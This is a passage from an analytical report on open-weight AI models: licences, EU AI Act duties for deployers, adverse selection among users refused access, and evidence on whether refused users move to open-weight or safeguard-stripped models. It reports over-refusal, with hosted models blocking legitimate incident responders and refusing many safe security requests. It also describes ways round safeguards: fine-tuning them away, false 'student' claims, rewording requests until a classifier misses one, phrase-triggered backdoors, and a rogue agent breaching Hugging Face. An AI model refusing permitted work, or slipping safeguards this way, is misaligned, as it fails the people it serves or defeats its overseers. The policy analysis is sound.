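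Cisco, which makes a tool for tracing models, warns that a publisher can describe a model as "trained from scratch" when it is a modified copy of another one. The original's license restrictions may still apply to the copy. If someone reports a flaw in the original, a hospital using the copy will not know that its own model may have the same flaw.

### What licences and contracts leave to the deployer

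The licence sets out what the hospital may do with an open-weight model. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that models described as open have widely varying terms. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use, generally allows commercial use, modification and redistribution if the user keeps the required notices. It also provides the work "as is", without warranties, and excludes most claims for damages against the people who made it.

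Other developers write their own licences. Cooley lists limits on commercial use, acceptable-use rules, caps on volume, branding requirements and bans on using the model's output to train a competitor. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 contains several of these. A company with more than 700 million monthly users has to ask Meta for a separate licence, and the accompanying acceptable-use policy forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine. A hospital with licensed doctors could probably satisfy both terms, but a start-up selling a symptom checker might have trouble with the second.

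The Llama 3.1 licence also requires the user to indemnify Meta, which means covering Meta's losses from third-party claims that arise from the user's own use of the model. Many hosted services do the reverse and promise to indemnify customers if the model's output infringes a copyright. Cooley advises companies that run their own models to plan for no indemnity from the developer, whether for infringement or for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. Hosted customers should also check their contracts, because an indemnity for copyright claims would not cover a hospital if the model left an allergy out of a patient summary.

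Use restrictions in a licence are a weak control on misuse. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, observed in its 2024 report on open models that these restrictions can be hard to enforce. The hospital will probably obey them because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but the man in the earlier example, who downloaded a model to get code for exploiting a software flaw, has little reason to.

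Hosted services also shift responsibility to users through their terms. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) summarises two studies of this. Pandit and colleagues examined the terms of six consumer AI services and found that users had substantial responsibility but limited control. Treude found that the terms of AI coding tools repeatedly made developers responsible for correctness, safety and legal compliance. So a hospital that chooses a hosted model gets help with the technical work but may still be responsible for the result.

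### EU duties along the supply chain

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these duties to the model's developer. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that want to build it into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, including its intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the kinds of data behind it. Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital that builds its own note-summarising tool may therefore be the provider of that tool as well as its user.

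Open-source models are partly exempt. Cooley, writing in August 2026 after that year's amendments to the Act, explains that their providers do not have to supply certain technical documentation or information for downstream companies. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training content. A hospital that runs an open-source model itself needs the developer's information more than a customer using a hosted model does, but the exemption removes the duty to provide it.

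The exemption covers only models that have a free and open-source licence and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or require large companies to get separate permission. Llama 3.1 would therefore not qualify, because its licence requires separate permission for companies with more than 700 million users. The exemption also excludes models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does so. Providers of these models must supply the downstream documentation even if they publish the weights, and they must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

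A company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning all 405 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of hospital notes would take roughly 6 × 405 billion × 100 million operations, or 2.4 × 10²⁰, which is about one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Hardly any hospital will become a provider this way, even though fine-tuning well below the threshold can undo a model's safeguards. Computing power is therefore a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk.

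Changing what the model is for matters more. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of that system. The Act counts emergency patient triage as high-risk. If the hospital's emergency department started using the note summariser to decide which patients to see first, the hospital could take on a provider's duties even if it hadn't changed the model's weights. A provider's duties include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and designing the system so that people can oversee it. An organisation that only uses a high-risk system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee it and keeping logs.

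The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 (Alation, 2026) for AI in medical devices and other products that already have their own safety laws. In the meantime, the hospital still has to follow data-protection and medical-device law. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models do not cover open-weight ones, so an American hospital may not be able to rely on such a review.

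### When nobody has assigned the duty

Programmes that give researchers access to AI often leave responsibility unclear. On 19 September 2026, Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 access routes for academic and non-profit researchers. Ten met the study's criteria. AI developers ran six of these, universities or consortia ran three, and a public agency ran one. Two separate AI-assisted reviews classified each programme's terms.

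Both reviews found that nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, but the terms were much vaguer about what happened after approval. Six programmes did not state how long access lasted. One review found that five did not state who was liable for the model's use or for people added to the account, while the other found seven. The reviews differed mainly on whether a rule that makes someone manage an account also makes that person liable. Their agreement on liability was fairly low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.355 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). With only ten programmes, this only roughly indicates that about half or more do not state publicly who is liable, though private contracts may do so.

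Lavinda also followed one case first-hand, having received an award as a researcher at an American university. The developer had granted a workspace for 25 people. University policy required staff to ask the IT department before acquiring any AI tool, even a free one, so Lavinda sent a request that described the planned work and excluded confidential data. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later nobody had given a substantive reply. Although the policy required staff to ask, nobody appeared to be responsible for answering. A single case cannot show how common such delays are.

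### Responsibility without the means to act

A contract can make a hospital responsible for the safety of a model it deploys, but the hospital also needs information, skilled staff and the authority to act on what they find. Liability may not lead anyone to spend more on safety, and even a hospital willing to spend the money may be unable to test for some hazards.

The shortage of information begins with the developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. Some developers provide more information. NVIDIA, for example,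 estimates the residual risk of its products and records the evaluation data in model cards, which are documents describing a model. This gives the hospital a starting point, but NVIDIA cannot know how the hospital's doctors will use the summaries.

One advantage of open weights is that the hospital can inspect the model itself, which a hosted customer cannot do. NVIDIA's *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?* makes this argument and lists what an audit should cover, including the model file, any available training data, the prompts, the guardrails and the model's behaviour under attack. Few hospitals employ people who can do all of this, so most would need to hire outside experts to benefit.

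Shared tools may reduce the skill deployers need. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026, with tests and training methods for finding and reducing risks. The company Artificial Analysis uses the risk categories from the October guidance in a public safety ranking of open and closed models. A hospital could use the ranking to choose between models before testing any.

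The computing needed to fix a known weakness can cost very little. Scale AI trained a larger Nemotron model to refuse requests to profile people by traits such as religion or national origin. Its refusal rate rose from 8 to 59 percent after 27 hours of processor time, which cost about $186. But Scale AI first had to write a test with 260 such requests and a lawful version of each. Even after the training, the model failed to refuse about four in ten of the profiling requests. A hospital could easily afford the processor time, but would have more trouble finding people who know which weaknesses to look for and how to write a fair test.

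The hospital can test for medical errors better than for any other hazard. Its doctors could take 500 old notes, remove an allergy or a test result from some of them, and count how often the model points out the gap. A developer could not do this as well, because it doesn't have the notes or know how the doctors write them. But this test would not find a backdoor triggered by a phrase that appears in none of the notes, even if the doctors added another 5,000 notes without the phrase.

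The hospital has to limit the damage from a hazard like that instead. It can give the summariser access to one patient's record at a time, withhold passwords from it and block its connection to the internet. The backdoor in the ProjectDiscovery experiment worked because the model was running in a coding tool with access to the project's credentials. Even with these limits, the same model could still write a false summary in the hospital, so a doctor would have to check the summary against the notes before relying on it for treatment.

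## Why can screening leave a riskier group behind?

Screening that works even moderately well rejects malicious people more often than legitimate ones. The rejected group therefore contains a higher share of malicious people than the group that applied. If they can find another model, its provider gets a riskier mix of users than a random sample of applicants would contain. Economists have studied this problem, called adverse selection, in insurance and lending. Nobody appears to have published a model of it for access to AI, so applying it to AI is an inference from those fields.

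### Used cars and health insurance

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes how good used cars can leave the market. Owners know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so all the cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so some may keep theirs. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of good cars withdraw.

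In Akerlof's numerical example, the whole market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2, which buyers value at only three-quarters of p, so no cars are sold.

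Insurance works much the same way, except that the customer has the hidden information. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out and the insurer keeps those who expect to claim. Akerlof used this to explain why older Americans found it so hard to buy medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of those over 65.

Akerlof also described a kind of sorting closer to what an AI gate does. Most Americans with medical insurance had it through a group scheme, usually at work, and people generally needed adequate health to hold a job. These schemes therefore selected healthier people, and anyone selling insurance to the rest faced a less healthy group, even if none of those people had thought about premiums.

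### Borrowers whom other banks have refused

Lending is the closest parallel, because a person refused by one bank can apply to another. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that test applicants imperfectly and independently of each other. With more banks, a risky applicant has more chances to pass a test by luck, so more people get loans and the average borrower is less creditworthy.

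Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, modeled how the mix of good and bad borrowers changes with each refusal. In this model, a bank cannot tell a first-time applicant from one that another bank has just turned down. In each round, banks approve a larger share of the good borrowers than of the bad ones, so each pool of refused applicants is worse than the one before. The "winner's curse" is that the bank that wins such a customer may be the one that misjudged them.

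New banks should have the highest loan losses, because people whom older banks have refused can apply to them as soon as they open. Shaffer tested this on nearly half a million quarterly records from US commercial banks between 1986 and 1995. New banks wrote off a smaller share of their loans than average in their first year, presumably because loans take time to go bad. In years three to six they wrote off roughly twice the share that mature banks did, and the gap did not close until about year ten. In a separate comparison of nearly 3,000 mature banks, those in cities with more banks had higher losses.

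These results fit the theory but do not prove it. New banks might lend badly because they are inexperienced, although US regulators required them to have experienced people in key posts. Banks in crowded markets might also relax their lending standards to compete. Shaffer acknowledged that the data could not separate these explanations.

Lenders look for people who will not repay, while an AI developer looks for people who will do harm. Banks' checks for money laundering are closer in purpose to the developer's screening. FATF (2014), the intergovernmental body that sets standards for those checks, criticised banks for "de-risking", or dropping whole classes of customers to avoid risk. It warned that this could force people into less regulated channels, where their money is harder to trace. In another statement, FATF said that de-risking may increase the risk of money laundering and terrorist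 financing in this way. FATF was still gathering evidence on the scale of the problem when it gave its 2014 warning.

### From banks to AI models

AI researchers have applied the lemons idea to other problems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, ran an experiment in which people chose between AI systems without knowing how good each one was. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, considered employers who cannot judge an AI agent's ability before they hire it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) applies adverse selection to companies that seek insurance for AI agents. All three concern hidden facts about AI systems or the companies behind them, whereas a gate has to deal with users' hidden intentions.

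*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places with very little oversight. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where someone can audit them, but Gomes expects people who specifically want to avoid oversight to leave anyway. This effect is adverse selection, though Gomes does not use the term or model how large or risky the remaining group would be.

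A hypothetical scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, illustrates the same movement between two hosted providers. One company, OrionAI, enforces strict safeguards while its rival, NovaMind, quietly loosens its own. Most of the high-paying borderline and malicious users then move to NovaMind.

A bank that accepts too many bad risks sees the losses in its own accounts and can tighten its tests. By contrast, people can download an open-weight model without applying to anyone, and nobody can monitor the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone whom a hosted provider refuses may therefore face no second test, and perhaps nobody will notice that the mix of users has become riskier.

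### The odds among refused applicants

The size of the effect depends on two approval rates. Let g be the share of legitimate applicants that a gate approves, and b the share of malicious ones. The gate refuses 1 − g of the legitimate applicants and 1 − b of the malicious ones. Dividing the number of malicious people it refuses by the number of legitimate people it refuses gives this rule:

**odds of malice among the refused = odds among all applicants × (1 − b) / (1 − g)**

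Shaffer's model of borrowers has the same rule in different symbols. When g is larger than b, the fraction is greater than 1 and the refused group is riskier than the applicants were.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted model and 100 of them are malicious, so the odds that an applicant is malicious are 1 to 99. The gate approves 90 percent of legitimate applicants and 20 percent of malicious ones. The fraction is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, so the odds among the refused are 8 to 99. The table also includes a second gate that is equally accurate, makes independent errors, and screens only the people the first one refused.

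| Group | Legitimate | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Approved by the first gate | 8,910 | 20 | 0.22% |
| Refused by the first gate | 990 | 80 | 7.5% |
| Then approved by the second gate | 891 | 16 | 1.8% |
| Refused by both | 99 | 64 | 39% |

The numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to replace them with measured ones. It can count its refusals, but it cannot measure b without knowing which applicants were malicious.

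In this example, a refused person is more than seven times as likely as the average applicant to be malicious. But 990 of the 1,070 refused people are legitimate, so a provider that treated an earlier refusal as proof of bad intent would be wrong about 93 percent of the time.

The second provider's test is as good as the first's, but the people it approves are about eight times as likely to be malicious because it started with a riskier group. It gives access to 891 legitimate people, most of those the first provider wrongly rejected, but also admits 16 malicious ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each group does with the model. Shaffer found something similar in lending. Cities with more banks had higher loan losses but also faster growth in household incomes, possibly because additional borrowers put their loans to good use, though the data could not establish the cause.

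Approving more legitimate applicants can make the refused group much more malicious on average. If the first gate approved 99 percent of legitimate applicants instead of 90 percent, it would refuse only 99 of them, along with the same 80 malicious people, and the refused group would be 45 percent malicious. The number of malicious people downstream would not rise, and 891 more legitimate people would have access. A high malicious share among the refused therefore doesn't show that a gate is bad, since a perfect gate would refuse only malicious people.

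Attackers can also change the approval rates. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses ways to screen users, such as timing their answers to questions that would plausibly take an attacker longer. It also warns that attackers might manipulate the information a system uses to identify them. If forged documents raised b to 0.9, the same as g, the refused group would be no riskier than the applicants as a whole, but the gate would have let in 90 of the 100 malicious people. If attackers prepared their paperwork more carefully than honest applicants did, b could exceed g, and the refused group would then be safer than the applicants as a whole.

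A gate that refuses everybody does not sort people. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026, both approval rates fell to zero and the fraction in the rule became 1. The group without access had the same mix as the model's users, but it was far larger than the group an ordinary gate would have refused.

### What happens when they join other users

The refused group usually joins a service that already has other users. Suppose all 1,070 people move to a service with 10,000 existing users, 100 of them malicious. The service now has 11,070 users, of whom 180 are malicious. The malicious share rises from 1 percent to 1.6 percent, a change the provider could easily miss in its averages. But its abuse team has to deal with 80 percent more malicious users.

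The operators of a small service would notice the change sooner. If the service started with 500 users, five of them malicious, the new arrivals would raise the malicious share from 1 percent to 5.4 percent.

Research on social media suggests that the size of the receiving service can also matter in other ways. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) looks at people who moved to Voat, a rival to the discussion site Reddit, after Reddit banned their communities. The first large wave, in June 2015, crashed Voat's servers when the site was still very small. By the time Reddit banned several QAnon conspiracy communities in 2018, Voat had many more users, including people in similar communities. The study suggests that if enough newcomers arrive at once, they may change a site's norms instead of adapting to them.

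The simple arithmetic leaves this out because it assumes that the existing 10,000 users keep behaving as before. That assumption is probably safer for an AI model than for a forum, since people who use the same model rarely meet. It would be less safe where users share jailbreaks or altered versions of the model.

### A riskier group can still do less harm

The malicious share is a poor measure of total harm, which also depends on how many people move to the substitute and what they can do with it. Suppose each malicious user does harm h1 with the restricted model and h2 with the substitute, and a share d of the malicious people refused access move to the substitute.

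Without a gate, all 100 malicious applicants use the restricted model and do 100h1 of harm. With the gate, 20 of them still get in and do 20h1. Of the other 80, a share d move and do 80 × d × h2. Subtracting the harm with the gate from the harm without it gives the amount prevented:

**harm prevented = 80(h1 − d h2)**

If h1 is 10, h2 is 6 and half of the 80 move to a substitute, the gate prevents 80 × (10 − 0.5 × 6), or 560 of the 1,000 units of harm. If all 80 move to a substitute that is just as useful to them, the gate prevents none.

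The gate can also increase total harm, but only if the substitute enables more harm per person than the restricted model does. Even a weaker model could do this if the hosted provider would have caught the user early. Suppose the provider would have closed a typical attacker's account after 10 units of harm, while the same person does 15 with an unmonitored model. If 80 percent of the refused attackers move, the formula gives 80 × (10 − 0.8 × 15) = −160, so the gate adds 160 units of harm. h2 should therefore reflect both the substitute's ability and the loss of the provider's monitoring.

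A single value of d can mislead when some people are much more dangerous than others. Suppose that 10 of the 80 are determined attackers who would each do 50 units of harm with either model, while the other 70 would each do 5. If only the attackers move, d is 12.5 percent. They still do 500 of the 850 units of harm that the whole group would have done, so the gate prevents 350 units, or about 41 percent, rather than the 87.5 percent that d might suggest.

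Reddit's restrictions on two communities provide some measured evidence of a smaller but more committed group. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed the pro-Trump r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates", as they moved to their own websites. The researchers compared the 120 days before and after each restriction. After the move, the number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 for r/The_Donald and from about 18,100 to 2,300 for r/Incels. The researchers concluded that the restrictions also reduced the number of posts and newcomers.

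Members who remained after the move posted more often than the average member had on Reddit. The researchers attributed this mainly to self-selection, because the people who moved had already been more active and their own activity fell afterwards. Measures of hostility rose among the r/The_Donald users, while most changes among the r/Incels users were not statistically significant. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found a similar pattern on Voat. Bans reduced the size and activity of the communities, but conspiracy users who left Reddit completely were more active and toxic on Voat than people from other banned communities. The comparison with AI misuse is limited because posting on a forum is very different from running a cyberattack, and because leaders organised the moves in both communities that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied. The studies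 still show that a group can become more extreme on average while its total activity falls.

The formula also leaves out the 990 legitimate people. Some may do nearly as well with another model, but a security tester who gives up may leave a flaw for somebody else to find. A full account of the gate would subtract the value of the work these people no longer do.

### Requests and hazards

The same rule applies to the requests that a classifier blocks. The earlier classifier blocked 99 percent of malicious requests and 5 percent of legitimate ones, so the odds that a blocked request is malicious are about 20 times (0.99 / 0.05) the odds for all requests. Most blocked requests are still legitimate, but a model that received only blocked requests would handle a much riskier mix.

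A penetration tester might use a hosted model for most of a job and an open-weight model for the few steps that the hosted one blocks. The tester does not count as having left the hosted model, because the account stays active. But the open-weight model gets the most dangerous-looking part of the job, possibly without the earlier conversation that set out the client's permission. Someone who reviews only one half of the work would find it harder to judge.

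A person can also retry a request more easily than an application. If each new wording of a malicious request had an independent 1 percent chance of passing the classifier, a person who tried 50 wordings would have about a 39 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that reviews whole accounts may notice the pattern long before the fiftieth attempt.

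Testing sorts hazards in a similar way. A developer fixes the hazards its tests find and releases the model with the ones they miss. It may also release a model despite a test result it could neither confirm nor rule out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model starts with 80 obvious hazards and 20 subtle ones, such as backdoors that respond only to a rare phrase. The developer's tests catch 95 percent of the obvious hazards and 10 percent of the subtle ones. After the fixes, 4 obvious hazards and 18 subtle ones remain.

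Testing was worthwhile because it cut the total number of hazards from 100 to 22, but the share that are subtle rose from 20 percent to 82 percent. A deployer, such as the hospital with its note summariser, therefore inherits fewer hazards than the developer had, but most of them are hard to find. If the hospital only reruns the developer's tests, it may find nothing, because those tests already missed the remaining hazards. A clean result would then be very weak evidence of safety.

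This example involves handover rather than displacement, because hazards, unlike refused users, cannot switch to another provider. Attackers can still search for the hazards, and the person who planted a backdoor can trigger it in one attempt even if testers never did in a million.

### When the effect weakens or disappears

Sorting does no damage downstream if the refused people can't find a substitute for the model. In the example, h2 is then zero and the gate prevents the full 80h1. This is most plausible for opportunistic attackers, who have few resources. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates them from sophisticated attackers, who may be able to steal a model's weights or copy its abilities, and considers the case in which opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute. The protection lasts only until somebody releases a substitute.

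Some people also give up, which Shaffer calls applicant attrition. A borrower keeps applying only while the expected benefit of another application exceeds its cost, and each refusal makes success seem less likely. For an AI model, the result depends on who gives up. The odds that someone who moves is malicious equal the odds among everyone refused, multiplied by the malicious people's rate of moving and divided by the legitimate people's rate. If half of the 80 malicious people move but only a tenth of the 990 legitimate ones do, 29 percent of the new arrivals are malicious. With those rates reversed, the share is 1.6 percent, much lower than in the refused group as a whole. This might happen if most of the malicious people were only curious, while the legitimate ones had jobs to finish.

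When gates share information, they can stop a person whom one gate refused from getting in by trying the others. Shaffer compares 20 banks that each use an independent test, accurate 90 percent of the time, with 20 banks that all use one common test. The common test can produce the same overall loss rate even if it is only about 53 percent accurate, because an applicant who fails it at one bank fails it at all of them. Lenders commonly check consumer borrowers against the same credit records, which may be one reason Shaffer found that losses rose with the number of banks for commercial loans but not for consumer loans.

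However, that weak common test would also refuse about 47 percent of good borrowers, and they could not try elsewhere. In the AI example, two gates that always gave the same result would keep out all 80 malicious people and all 990 legitimate ones. Two independent gates would keep out 64 and 99. Sharing also works only between providers that have gates, so it does nothing about a model that anyone can download.

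Finally, many people choose a less guarded model for reasons unrelated to harm, so its users aren't necessarily a riskier group. Similarly, Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, report adverse selection in some insurance markets but not in others, and "advantageous selection" in some, where people with more cover are lower risks. This can happen when cautious people both buy more insurance and take fewer chances.

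Something similar may apply to open-weight models. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run models on their own machines. Members valued privacy, reliability, local control and the freedom to experiment, though some also wanted to avoid refusals. Other users, such as the bank Revolut, want to cut costs. A hospital that runs a model locally to protect patient records is probably a safer user than the average applicant to a hosted service.

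People who already use an open-weight model for privacy or cost can make the downstream group safer on average than the original applicants, even after the refused people arrive. Suppose there are 10,000 existing users, of whom only 20 are malicious. If all 1,070 refused people join them, including 80 who are malicious, the malicious share rises from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, still below the 1 percent among the original applicants. But the number of malicious users rises from 20 to 100.

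## Do the people and requests turned away move to open-weight models?

Some refused users do move to open-weight models, but the best-documented case involves security staff defending their own company. The evidence about people with harmful aims is much weaker. Threat reports from 2026 describe criminals who experiment with open-weight models to avoid bans, but also many who stay with hosted services by getting around refusals or opening new accounts. None of these sources includes data that follows a group of refused users over time, so they don't show what share move.

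### Hugging Face's incident responders

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into part of its systems. The agent collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

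The staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, using Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days.

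This is direct evidence of displacement, because the same people took the same task to another model after the refusal, and that model completed it. But refusals may not have been the only reason for the switch. According to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC that using the hosted models, which included Anthropic's Fable 5, was also slower and more expensive. Running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company, and a security team might choose a local model for that reason even if no provider ever refused it.

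Hugging Face distributes open-weight models and so has an interest in promoting them, but it said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before an incident, which would make the move to an open-weight model quicker next time.

Hugging Face's move to an open-weight model was also partly reversible. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reported that the attacker was an agent built with OpenAI's own technology, and that OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. A provider can win back a legitimate user once it knows who the user is, though Hugging Face was admitted only after the analysis that the safeguards had blocked.

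Hugging Face had good reasons to publish its experience, while a criminal who switched to an open-weight model would want to keep quiet about it. This case therefore doesn't show that defenders switch more often than attackers.

### An incentive to move

The benchmark *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) compares how hosted and open-weight models respond to the same security requests. It contains 430 tasks built from known software flaws and hacking-competition challenges. In each task, the model had to find and explain a flaw, then write a proof of concept (code that demonstrates the flaw), and finally write an exploit that used the flaw to take control of a system or steal information. Ten models were each given all 1,290 phases, three per task, and every phase started with a fresh conversation.

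A proof of concept may only crash a program or may be most of the way to a working attack, so three security experts rated each one by how much work an attacker would still have to do. The researchers counted the lower two of the four levels as safe, along with all the analysis requests, and everything else as risky.

| Models | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused | Risky tasks completed, where researchers could check |
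|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% | 41% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |

Five of the seven closed models refused every proof of concept and every exploit. These five turned down between 28 and 62 percent of all safe requests, because 157 of the proofs of concept were in the safe group and some of the models also refused to analyse code. The three open-weight models refused none, five and ten of the 1,290 phases. A model that rarely refuses is still a poor substitute if it can't do the work, but the open-weight models completed most of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

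Nearly all the refusals came from the hosting service. For the closed models, content filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 refusals, and the models themselves declined the other 28. All ten of MiMo's refusals also came from a filter run by the company hosting it, so someone running MiMo privately would not have encountered it.

The researchers used the open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers one interface to many models and hosts, so they did not need their own hardware. A refused user can do the same and may only have to select a different model. The new host could still monitor the requests, so this switch loses less oversight than moving to a private copy.

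Explaining their work did little to help legitimate users with the newer models. On 50 of the tasks, Saebo and colleagues added a short introduction from a student, a company security engineer, an authorised penetration tester or someone running a benchmark. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed its behaviour. The share of safe requests that Opus 5.5 accepted fell from 53 percent to between 37 and 51 percent, depending on the introduction. The older GPT-5.6 Terra refused 55 percent of risky requests without an introduction but only 21 percent when the user claimed to be a student, so a dishonest user could avoid many refusals by making that claim.

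These results show that security workers and attackers both have an incentive to move, but the benchmark had no real users, so it could not measure how many would. It also ran each model only once. None of the ten was a restricted model such as Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber, and a tester approved for one of those has less reason to leave. The experts' ratings are also uncertain, because when two experts rated the same proof of concept, they disagreed about whether it was safe or risky in about 18 percent of the pairs compared.

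GPT-6 Astra refused five of the 430 analysis requests, so a tester who used it would need another model only for the later phases. Some refused users would not have to switch at all, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra often did a lot of work before a filter stopped them. In 12 refused phases, they had already left working code in the user's files, but a provider that counts refusals would count those phases as successfully blocked.

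People often stay with a service despite a strong incentive to leave. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against 23 cents for open ones, but handled nearly 80 percent of the tokens. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, explained that companies build tools around a model and find it expensive to switch. The balance may have shifted by July 2026, since CNA reported that GLM-5.2 had climbed quickly in OpenRouter's usage charts. But GLM-5.2 was also cheap and good at coding, so we can't infer from its rise how many of its users had been refused elsewhere.

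### Models with their safeguards removed

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the company 10a Labs tried to count the open-weight models that people had altered to remove their safeguards. It covered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers found 17,727 candidate repositories (project pages) by searching for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collecting everything published by 15 prolific producers. They then used GPT-5 to sort the candidates.

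GPT-5 classed 3,471 of the repositories as original models with their safeguards removed and another 8,164 as compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, an average of 2.4 copies per original. Most of the rest were false positives. No human checked a sample of GPT-5's classifications, so the error rate is unknown. The counts may also include duplicates, since more than one repository can hold the same model.

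The researchers also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that used or recommended these models. They found 1,643 applications and classed 411 of them (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on safeguards being absent. They classed the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group at 37 percent, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing software at 16 percent each.

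The 25 percent figure is a share of published applications and doesn't directly measure how many people use them. Some of the 411 may have no users, and one popular chatbot may have thousands. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, or roughly seven each, so most were probably small projects. But the search missed private software, and a careful criminal would be more likely to keep a tool private.

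If refusals were pushing people towards these models, the number of applications might rise when hosted providers tightened their safeguards. 10a Labs did not test this, but it found another explanation for the growth. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The faster growth began in mid-2025, when Ollama, a program for running models locally, made the altered models easier to install. The supply of new models did not surge until November, so easier installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

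The data also stop too early to show any effect of the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced from April 2026. The census shows that users who were refused had plenty of substitutes by then, but not how many of the people who downloaded them had ever been refused. Some wanted sexual role-play, and others may have wanted privacy or simply been curious.

### Which models do offenders use?

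The closest evidence about an offender who was refused comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose account OpenAI later banned, asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had eventually gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger operation against critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to the reports, the operation used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

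The refusal apparently did not stop the campaign. Whether another model replaced ChatGPT is less clear, because an organisation with hundreds of staff could have planned the campaign without AI. If the staff did use a local model, they may have been using it before the refusal. The user also kept returning to ChatGPT for editing until OpenAI closed the account.

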